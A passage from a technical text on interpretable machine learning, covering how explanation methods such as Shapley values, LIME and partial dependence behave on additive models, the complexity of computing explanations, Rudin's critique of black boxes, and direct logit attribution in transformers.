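The text is the model only if anyone who follows it gets the same prediction as the program, up to a stated rounding error, for every input the program accepts. The text must therefore include all terms, the constant, any transformations, and the rules for missing or extreme values. Even rounding can matter. If the hospital's software printed an age coefficient of 0.0449 as 0.04, the printed formula would be off by 0.39 in log-odds for an 80-year-old.

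A reader can check this by writing a new program from the text alone and comparing its predictions with the original's. It is best to start with real cases from the intended use, and the largest difference is more informative than the average. If the two programs agree on 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of such cases, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They could still disagree on rare cases, which a random sample can easily miss.

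Additive models allow a more thorough check, which compares the two programs on one reference case and on every case that differs from it in a single feature. If both programs are additive and agree on all these cases, they agree everywhere, because their difference is a sum of terms that are all zero. With 20 features of 10 bins each, this takes 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 comparisons. But a hidden random forest may contain interactions, which this check might miss. To rule out a hidden forest, someone has to read the code that makes the predictions and see whether it uses anything the text leaves out.

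Running the text itself is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Doctors do this when they add up the points on a card, as does a company that compiles Ravina and colleagues' C++ function.

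## How does reading a model differ from explaining one that cannot be read?

Nobody can understand a model made of a thousand interacting trees by reading it, but we can still run it on any case. Many post-hoc explanation methods only need to run the model on altered cases and summarise how its predictions change. Three of the best known are partial dependence, Shapley values and LIME. Applying them to a model we can already read helps show what they measure, because we know what the answer should be.

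For an 80-year-old with diabetes, the hospital's additive readmission model adds 0.50 for age and 0.72 for diabetes to a baseline of −1.22, which gives log-odds of 0.

### Three methods on an additive model

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. We set feature j to a value a in every case, leave the rest of each case alone, and average the predictions:

PDⱼ(a) = [f(case 1 with xⱼ = a) + … + f(case n with xⱼ = a)]/n

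In an additive model, feature j contributes fⱼ(a) to all n predictions, and the other terms don't depend on a. Therefore

PDⱼ(a) = fⱼ(a) + b + the average heights of the other curves

If the curves are centred, those averages are zero, so the partial dependence plot for age is the age curve moved down by 1.22. This holds even if the features are correlated, as long as we average the log-odds and not the probabilities.

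Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players of a game, and a method called SHAP made them popular in machine learning after 2017. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S have the patient's values and the other features vary as in the data. We start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes v. For our patient there are two possible orders:

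- Age first: −1.22, then −0.72, then 0. Age adds 0.50 and diabetes adds 0.72.
- Diabetes first: −1.22, then −0.50, then 0. Diabetes adds 0.72 and age adds 0.50.

The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders. With p features it is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In an additive model, adding feature j always replaces the average height of its curve with the height at the patient's value. The second bracket is thus the same for every S, and

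φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average height of fⱼ

which is the contribution we could have read off the centred curve. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, checked this with an additive model trained on travel data. The values from Kernel SHAP, a widely used program that approximates Shapley values, lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

LIME also explains one prediction at a time. It creates artificial cases zᵢ by randomly changing the patient's features, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results by minimising

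Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − c₀ − c₁sᵢ₁ − … − cₚsᵢₚ)²

The weight πᵢ is larger for artificial cases that resemble the patient. In the usual version for tabular data, sᵢⱼ is 1 if case i falls in the same bin as the patient on feature j, and 0 otherwise. LIME also often limits how many features the linear model uses.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that when LIME explains an additive model, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's curve. Because LIME changes the features independently, the coefficient is the curve's average height in the patient's bin minus its average height outside that bin. With the hospital's age groups, the age curve averages 0.5 in the 75–84 group and −0.125 outside it, so LIME gives age a coefficient of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

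| Account of the prediction | Age | Diabetes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred curves | +0.50 | +0.72 | the average patient |
| Shapley values | +0.50 | +0.72 | the average patient |
| LIME | +0.63 | +0.90 | patients in other groups |
| Partial dependence | −0.72 | −0.50 | log-odds of zero |

All four rows are correct. They differ because each uses a different starting point, much as the coefficients of a categorical feature depend on the reference category.

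The curves still contain more information than an explanation of one prediction. A Shapley value of +0.50 gives the height of the age curve at 80 but doesn't show its height at 70 or 90. To recover the whole curve, someone would have to explain the predictions for many patients of different ages and plot the results. Even then, they could be sure the plot was the curve only if they already knew the model was additive.

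### Two versions of the Shapley value

In the calculation above, the features outside S varied as they do in the whole dataset, regardless of the patient's known values. This is the marginal version, which many papers call interventional. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the patient's known values. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

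For correlated features they can differ a lot. Suppose a model uses only waist circumference and returns 1 for a wide waist and −1 for a narrow one. Half of all people have a wide waist, half have a high BMI, and the two measurements agree for 90% of people. The average output for people with a high BMI is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the model never uses BMI. The versions divide the output as follows:

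| Person | Marginal: waist, BMI | Conditional: waist, BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Wide waist, high BMI | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Wide waist, low BMI | 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4 |

For the first person, BMI adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.4. The conditional value for waist also changes with the person's BMI, so no curve for waist alone can reproduce it. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that the marginal version recovers the curves of an additive model no matter how the features depend on each other, while the conditional version needs independent features.

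Some researchers still prefer the conditional version. Enouen and Liu (2025) argue in *InstaSHAP* that the marginal version puts too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, as Chen and colleagues argued about BMI. The marginal version is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

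However, computing the marginal version requires combining values from different people, and some of the combinations may be very rare or impossible. An additive model handles these like any others, because none of its terms depends on the combination, but a neural network can behave arbitrarily on cases unlike its training data. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of a discriminatory model.

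### What goes wrong when features interact

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the model be

f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂

Its four outputs are

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | −1 | 3 |
| x₁ = −1 | 1 | −3 |

When both features are 1, the output is −1, while the average output is 0. If we add x₁ first, the average rises to 1, so x₁ contributes 1. If we add x₂ first, the average stays at 0, and adding x₁ then lowers it to −1, so x₁ contributes −1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is −1, so the two values add up to the output. But changing x₁ from 1 to −1 moves the output from −1 to 1, so a Shapley value of 0 doesn't mean that x₁ has no effect here.

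Partial dependence fails differently. Its plot for x₂ is flat because the average output is 0 at both values of x₂, although changing x₂ always moves the output by 4. Its plot for x₁ rises from −1 to 1, which is the right direction when x₂ is −1, but when x₂ is 1, raising x₁ lowers the output.

LIME's coefficients depend on how quickly its weights fall as cases become less similar to the original. Suppose it multiplies an artificial case's weight by w for each feature that differs from the original case. With w = 1, all cases count equally and the coefficient of x₁ is +2. With w = 1/3 it is 0, and with w = 1/10 it is about −1.3. Only as w approaches zero does it approach −2, the difference between the model's outputs for x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 when x₂ is 1. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that changing one of LIME's settings can make important features disappear from the explanation even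 when the model is linear.

These calculations are all correct, but one number per feature isn't enough to describe this function. Anyone who can see the formula can instead work out the effect of either feature by substituting values into it.

### From Shapley values back to additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg explain exactly what happens to the interactions. If we split the model into terms, as in the functional ANOVA, the Shapley value gives each feature its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

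φⱼ = fⱼ + ½ × (its two-feature terms) + ⅓ × (its three-feature terms) + …

In the example, x₁ has its own term, equal to 1, and shares an interaction of −2 with x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, and that of x₂ is 0 − 1 = −1. The zero comes from two effects that cancel, and nobody could tell from the value alone that x₁ had any effect.

To separate such effects, Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of explanations called n-Shapley values. The first order is the ordinary Shapley value. The second order adds a number for every pair of features, the third adds one for every group of three, and so on. At the second order, our case has +1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −2 for the pair. Changing the sign of x₁ reverses the signs of the first and last numbers, which gives the correct output, −1 + 2 = 1.

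If a model contains interactions of at most n features, its n-Shapley values for a given case are exactly the values of its terms, provided that the marginal version is used or the features are independent. Ordinary Shapley values, where n is 1, therefore describe a GAM exactly, and second-order values describe a GA2M. If the explanation's order is lower than that of the model's largest interactions, it divides those interactions among smaller groups of features.

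Raising the order of an explanation soon makes it too long to read. With ten features, the full decomposition has 1,023 terms besides the constant. The full decomposition is also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover chessboard-like patterns in several dimensions from samples of up to a million cases. They could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but could only detect one among seven. Small samples also produced false effects for single features and smaller groups of features.

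A function with large interactions can still be easy to explain in another way. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar known cases, showed very strong interactions in experiments and tended to be less accurate than the GAM. But one can explain each of its predictions by showing the few cases behind it.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the cases into regions to try to keep explanations short. In our example, a split on x₂ would be enough. Where x₂ is 1, the function is −x₁, and where x₂ is −1, it is 3x₁. Neither region has an interaction left to divide between the features, so the methods agree about x₁. The algorithm looks for such splits automatically, somewhat like a decision tree. A model with many strong interactions would presumably need many regions, which would make the explanation long again.

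### When explanations disagree

Most people who use explanation methods have no formula to check them against, so they often compare several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

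Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. They used eight models and four datasets of tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 for individual pixels.

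But how much of this is error? *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods set out to compute the same quantity from the same starting point. The hospital's straight-line model, with its coefficients of 0.04 for age and 0.9 for diabetes, shows why. Here are three explanations for a 50-year-old with diabetes:

| Method | Age | Diabetes |
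|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value | −0.60 | +0.72 |

The three methods differ on which feature ranks first and on the sign for age, yet all of them describe the same weighted sum correctly. The gradient is the effect of one more year, gradient × input is the effect of age relative to age zero, and the Shapley value is the effect relative to the average age of 65.

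Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a starting case. But the two groups consistently disagreed with each other. We would expect this pattern for logistic regression if the path starts at zero, because the methods within each group then rank the features identically. So at least some of the disagreement doesn't come from complex models or poor approximations. They also found that disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, which is consistent with interactions adding to it.

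People who don't know what each method computes still struggle to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to about two dozen researchers and practitioners, 86% of the answers showed that participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

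Even when explanation methods agree, they can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of models that detect floods in radar images. The paper also examines how a single method's results vary with the way it alters the image. In the example with x₁ and x₂, LIME with w = 1/3 and the Shapley value both give x₁ exactly zero, so their agreement would make a reader more confident in a mistake.

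Explanations can also disagree because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared feature attributions across 24 datasets for models that made the same predictions. The attributions were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. A better explanation method wouldn't necessarily remove this disagreement, because models can make the same predictions on the available cases and still compute different functions. The nearly best additive models of Zhong and colleagues have this problem too, although readers can at least see how their curves differ.

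### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong for a tenth of the cases and we don't know which ones, we can't rely on it for any of them. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should usually use models that people can read from the start.

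Rudin defines an explanation as something that imitates the model, and the first step is sound for explanations of that kind. If five curves reproduce every prediction of a neural network, the network is unnecessary. Ravina and colleagues followed much the same reasoning when they replaced their trees with simplified curves and used the curves to make predictions.

But many explanations don't try to imitate the model. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been 3,000 euros higher. This explanation can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model, and the bank can check it by running the model once more. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean. A mean income can be correct without reproducing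 the distribution of incomes, but people need to know which question it answers.

This reply doesn't work for every method. Bordt and colleagues think that statements like the bank's have a clear meaning, but that feature importance scores mostly don't, because the many methods meant to measure importance give such different results. That seems a little too strong for Shapley values, which have a precise meaning as averages over orders. But hardly anyone wants to know that average. The applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and the Shapley value is misleading about that in the example with x₁ and x₂.

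Rudin's point about the unreliable tenth also needs a qualification, because anyone who can run the model can check whether an imitation makes the same prediction for a particular case. They can't so easily check whether it does so for the same reason. Her best example is the dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a way that a linear model can't reproduce. ProPublica's model could still be a fair summary of how the scores differed between groups, but it couldn't establish what COMPAS computes.

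Rudin suggests calling the results of post-hoc methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which is close to what Bordt and colleagues mean by "statistics." They disagree more about whether these results are enough for an important decision than about what the methods produce.

Some of Rudin's objections to black boxes are about properties other than unreadability. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and she calculates that with typing errors in 1% of entries, over half of all questionnaires would contain at least one. The figure is about 73%, since 0.99¹³⁰ is about 0.27. But a readable sum of 130 terms would be affected by just as many typing errors. This is an argument for using fewer inputs, as readable models often do.

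Rudin's recommendation also depends on a readable model being available and about as accurate, which she argues is usual for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains. She allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box but says she has never encountered one. Her experience covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so it is weaker evidence about photographs or free text, where Enouen and Liu report that additive models are still far behind neural networks. When a readable model is less accurate, Lipton warns against giving up predictive power just to overcome people's resistance to new methods, because a model that doctors trust more could still lead to worse care.

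Lipton, who complains about heavily processed features, found with his colleagues that linear models of clinical records needed such features to approach a neural network's performance. This is a good argument against assuming that every linear model is readable. It has little force against Rudin, who asks for meaningful features and would presumably reject a formula full of unrecognisable columns. But it does make her claim about accuracy harder to support, because the readable model has to match the black box without those columns.

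Enouen and Liu recommend testing whether Shapley values are trustworthy on a dataset by training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy or predictions, the Shapley values can generally be trusted, and otherwise one should be wary. Matching the predictions is the safer check, since two equally accurate models can compute different functions. If the additive model passes, an organisation that is free to choose could use it instead of the black box, as Rudin recommends. Shapley values are therefore least reliable when no additive model can match the black box, which is when people most need an explanation.

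Summaries are still necessary when a model is readable. Bordt and colleagues note that inspecting a GAM can show how a prediction would change with an input, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use. Discrimination also depends on who the people are and what happens to them. The hospital can read from its age curve that the model adds 0.9 for patients over 85, but to find out whether the model wrongly flags too many of them, the hospital has to count how many of those flagged never came back.

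## Which questions about a readable model are hard to compute?

A computer can quickly count the patients whom a model wrongly flagged, because it only has to go through the hospital's records once. Other questions concern every input the model could receive, and there may be far too many inputs to go through, even if the model fits on a card.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how much work it takes to answer such questions. They imagine a journal whose software has rejected a paper. The author could get three kinds of explanation:

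- **Smallest change:** the software would accept the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas.
- **Sufficient reason:** the software rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it.
- **Share of completions:** the software accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that don't cite the journal.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can reverse the decision if their values change. People usually want the smallest set of either kind.

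Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists for it. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem, which is probably harder still.

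Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into a lower class. These are their results for models with yes-or-no features, where "easy" means solvable in polynomial time and "hard" means that researchers believe it isn't:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
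| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Share of completions | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The table supports the common view that trees and linear models are more readable than networks, but it doesn't rank trees and linear models against each other. Each leaf of a tree covers a known share of the possible inputs, so we can find the share of completions with a given decision by adding. But a sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite decision, and finding the fewest features that do so is hard.

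Barceló and colleagues' ranking depends on which questions they chose, and it measures the computation needed to answer them in the worst case, not the effort a person would need. They don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability.

### Guaranteeing a decision

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study these questions for GAMs in *Additive Models Explained*. They also ask how hard it is to compute Shapley values and to find out whether a feature can ever change a decision.

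Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has at least 11 points. One applicant has 18:

| Feature | Possible points | Applicant's points | Possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0, 3, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Payment history | 3, 5, 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Years in job | 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Savings | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |

The applicant is 7 points above the threshold. Because the points add up, the worst that can happen is that every feature we haven't fixed falls as far as it can. The decision is safe if those falls add up to 7 or less, so we fix the features with the largest possible falls first:

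1. If we fix nothing, the total can fall by 15.
2. If we fix income, it can still fall by 9.
3. If we also fix payment history, it can fall by only 5, and the decision is safe.

Fixing income alone would not have been enough, and neither would fixing any other single feature, because that would leave a larger possible fall in the score. Payment history gives this applicant the most points, but income comes first because its points could fall further.

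A common alternative starts with all four features and drops any that the guarantee doesn't need. If we happen to drop income first, the other three still guarantee approval and we can't drop any of them, even though a smaller set would also guarantee it. For linear classifiers, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that finding one such irreducible set takes about as long as sorting the features.

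The same ranking gives the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision. With the lowest income, the applicant would still have 12 points, but with the worst payment history as well, the total would be 8, so at least two features must change. This number doesn't show how much each feature must change, so it may be of little use to a refused applicant who wants to know how large a pay rise they need.

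### Counting the exceptions

Guaranteed explanations can be long. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls their size one of the most visible limitations of the approach, and instead studies sets of features that keep the decision the same with high probability. If we fix only the applicant's income, the other features have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and 17 of them lead to approval, so "because of your income" would be a good enough explanation for many purposes.

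We had to count combinations to find that the share is 17 out of 18. With 60 features of three values each, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations. By ranking the features, we can check whether the worst combination stays above the threshold, but not how many combinations do. Barceló and colleagues show that counting them is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-hard.

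If the points are small whole numbers, there is a shortcut. We go through the features one at a time and record only how many combinations lead to each total. With income fixed at 6 points, payment history brings the total to 9, 11 or 13, in one way each. Years in job then gives

| Total | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

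Savings adds 0 or 2, so the only total that stays below 11 is 9 + 0. That is one combination out of 18.

With 60 features worth 0 to 10 points each, the table has at most 601 totals. But if the coefficients have many decimal places, nearly every combination may have its own total, and the table can become as long as the full list of combinations. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the coefficients. The count is then exact for the rounded model, so the bank should also use that model to make its decisions.

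An approximate answer is often enough. Barceló and colleagues show that for linear classifiers, a computer can approximate the count as closely as we like in polynomial time, which is probably impossible for neural networks. For any model, 10,000 random completions usually estimate the share to within one percentage point, though the sample can easily miss very rare exceptions.

### Shapley values for scores and decisions

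The difficulty of counting also explains why a threshold makes Shapley values hard to compute. The bank's score is additive, so if the three income levels are equally common, the Shapley value of income is simply 6 − 3 = 3 points. (Bassan and colleagues' formula also divides by the number of features, which must be a slip, because the weights in a Shapley value add up to 1.)

For the decision, we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, so the average prediction is the share of combinations that the bank approves. If all values are equally common and independent, that share is 28 out of 54 before we fix anything and 17 out of 18 once we fix income. Income adds 43 percentage points if we fix it first. Every other step in the calculation needs similar shares, and Bassan and colleagues show that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard even for a linear classifier. The shortcut for small whole numbers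 works here too.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) reports a similar contrast without a threshold. When features are independent, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression. So the hospital can read the Shapley values for a patient's log-odds from its curves, but exact values for the probability may take far more computation. If the features depend on each other, even linear regression becomes hard, but only for the conditional version of Shapley values.

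### Can a feature ever change a decision?

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features worth 4 points each and a fourth worth 1 point, and it approves anyone with at least 8 points. The first three features can add up only to 0, 4, 8 or 12. Someone below 8 on those three has at most 4, and the fourth feature can raise that only to 5, so it never affects the decision, even though its coefficient isn't zero.

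To check whether a feature can ever change a linear classifier's decision, we have to find out whether the other features can reach a total just below the threshold. With many features and unrounded coefficients, this is hard to compute even if every feature has only two values. Bassan and colleagues attribute the proof to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), an earlier study of linear classifiers. An auditor who finds a non-zero coefficient for sex in a hiring model therefore can't tell from that coefficient whether sex could ever change a decision.

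The question becomes easy when the curves are smooth and the inputs are continuous, because we only need to check whether the feature's curve is flat. Under these conditions, the total from the other features can take every value between its lowest and its highest. So unless the model makes the same decision for everyone, some case lies close enough to the threshold for any curve that isn't flat to change the decision.

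### Inputs and components

Bassan and colleagues work out all these results for three kinds of input. A feature may have a few listed values, like those on the bank's card. It may have a large discrete range, such as an income in cents, which can have a billion values even though each takes only a few digits to write. Or it may be continuous. They also distinguish GAMs by whether their curves are splines, boosted trees (as in an EBM) or neural networks.

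| Inputs | Curves | Smallest sufficient reason or change | Whether a feature ever matters | Shapley values of the score | Share of completions, Shapley values of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few listed values | Any | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard, but easy with small whole numbers |
| Large discrete ranges | Splines | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Large discrete ranges | Trees, networks | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
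| Continuous | Splines | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Continuous | Trees, networks | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

To rank features by how far their curves can fall, we need the lowest point of each curve. If a feature takes only a few listed values, we can check the height at each one. For a spline, we can check the ends of its pieces and the points where the slope is zero. But in a neural network with one input, each layer can double the number of straight pieces in the curve, so 30 small layers can produce about a billion pieces. The hardness proof uses a network that computes the binary digits of its input and treats them as answers to separate yes-or-no questions, so a search along one axis becomes a search through all possible sets of answers.

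Some of the table's entries for trees seem to be wrong. The trees about one feature add up to a single lookup table, and if they contain 5,000 questions, it has at most 5,001 heights, which a computer can list. The proof for trees treats the question "is x at least 4?" as equivalent to reading the fours digit of x in binary. But 8 is at least 4, and its binary form, 1000, has a 0 in the fours place. So sufficient reasons, smallest changes and Shapley values of the score appear to be as easy to compute for EBMs as for splines. Deciding whether a feature ever matters is still hard for EBMs, because a stepped curve can jump over the threshold.

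For networks, one remedy is to divide the inputs into bins, and another is to use software that can prove limits on a network's output. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use such software to narrow down the lowest output of each one-feature network until they can rank the features. They then search the ranking for the point at which the decision becomes safe, letting the other features vary only within a small distance of their actual values. They also warn that a plot of a network's curve usually shows only sampled points, so a reader can miss a dip that would reverse the decision.

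Ranking features no longer works once a model contains interactions, because how far one feature's contribution can fall depends on the others. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason can then be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if no term involves more than a fixed number of features. In the paper's example, two pair terms share a feature x₂. The terms are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. Their total is always 1, so the decision stays positive whatever x₂ is. Adding the lowest value of each term would give −4 and wrongly suggest that the decision could change.

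Refaeli and colleagues nevertheless use separate lowest values as a shortcut. Any guarantee found this way is valid, but it may include more features than necessary. They can also find the true minimum efficiently if the model has few, sparsely overlapping interactions.

### What hardness means for a reader

A ten-feature model can still be readable despite these results. If each feature has five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and a computer can usually try them all within seconds. The hardness results describe how the work can grow with model size in the worst case, so a particular large model may still be easy to analyse.

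With 60 features, a person can still read each curve, and a computer can quickly find the smallest set of features that guarantees an applicant's loan. But if a regulator asks exactly what share of all possible applicants the bank would approve, the answer may be too hard to compute, even though the formula is additive. The bank may have to give an estimate or use coarser points.

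## Does additive structure help to read a neural network?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a long sum, and researchers rely heavily on it when they try to understand these networks.

A transformer takes a text split into tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If only two tokens were possible, this difference would be the log-odds.

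### The residual stream

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers for the token at that position. Each layer then computes another vector and adds it to the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Its final value is

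final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Most transformers alternate between attention layers, which copy information from other positions in the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Programs usually join the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so each head has its own term in the sum.

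To compute a token's logit, the transformer multiplies each entry of the final vector by a weight for that token and adds up the products. We can write this as u · x, where u is the token's list of weights and x is the final vector. If we ignore a normalisation step for the moment, then

logit = u · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = u · c₁ + u · c₂ + … + u · cₙ

where each c is the output of one component, such as a head or an MLP layer. Each term on the right is that component's direct contribution to the token's score. Elhage and colleagues computed it for individual heads as a "logit effect", and later papers call the method direct logit attribution.

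Suppose a tiny model with two numbers per vector has to complete "The capital of Denmark is". Its weights are (2, 1) for Copenhagen and (1, −1) for Oslo.

| Component | Output | Copenhagen | Oslo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention head | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| MLP layer | (−0.5, 2) | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum | (2, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The head contributes 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 to Copenhagen's logit, four times as much as the MLP layer. But adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so explaining the difference between two tokens' logits is often more useful. The head and the MLP layer contribute equally to Copenhagen's lead over Oslo, because the MLP layer acts mostly by lowering Oslo's logit. The lead of 6 makes Copenhagen about 400 times as probable as Oslo.

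Oslo is the reference category here, so choosing another city would give different contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the average logit instead, which compares a token with the whole vocabulary.

The sum can be split further, because a head's output is a sum over the positions it copies from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to measure how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

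### Where the addition stops

A transformer rescales the final vector before it computes the logits. One common method divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (2, 2) this divisor is 2, so Copenhagen's logit becomes 3 and the head's contribution becomes 2. If we delete the head, the remaining vector is (0.5, 1), the divisor falls to 0.79, and the logit is 2/0.79 = 2.53. Deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.47 instead of 2, because the smaller divisor enlarges everything that is left.

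A vector with two entries exaggerates the problem, but the problem is not small in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared direct logit attribution with each head's actual direct effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The attributions were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

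Attention is also only partly additive. A head takes a weighted average over positions, and the weights, called the attention pattern, depend on the tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers and no normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. However, a different text would have different patterns and therefore a different linear function.

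For models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues could read the heads' behaviour from the weights. Each head's contribution to the next word's score is a function of an earlier word and the present word, multiplied by a function of the earlier word and the next word. A head that raises the scores for both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise them for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often saw such errors. But just one of a head's tables has 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding these models to understanding a giant linear regression, and they mention the familiar difficulty with correlated inputs, where a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already does the same job.

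MLP layers make up about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function, so each input's effect on the unit's output depends on the other inputs. The output is still a separate term in the residual stream, but we can't divide it exactly among the unit's inputs.

A component can also affect the logits through later layers, which take the residual stream as their input, so its direct contribution can differ from its total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

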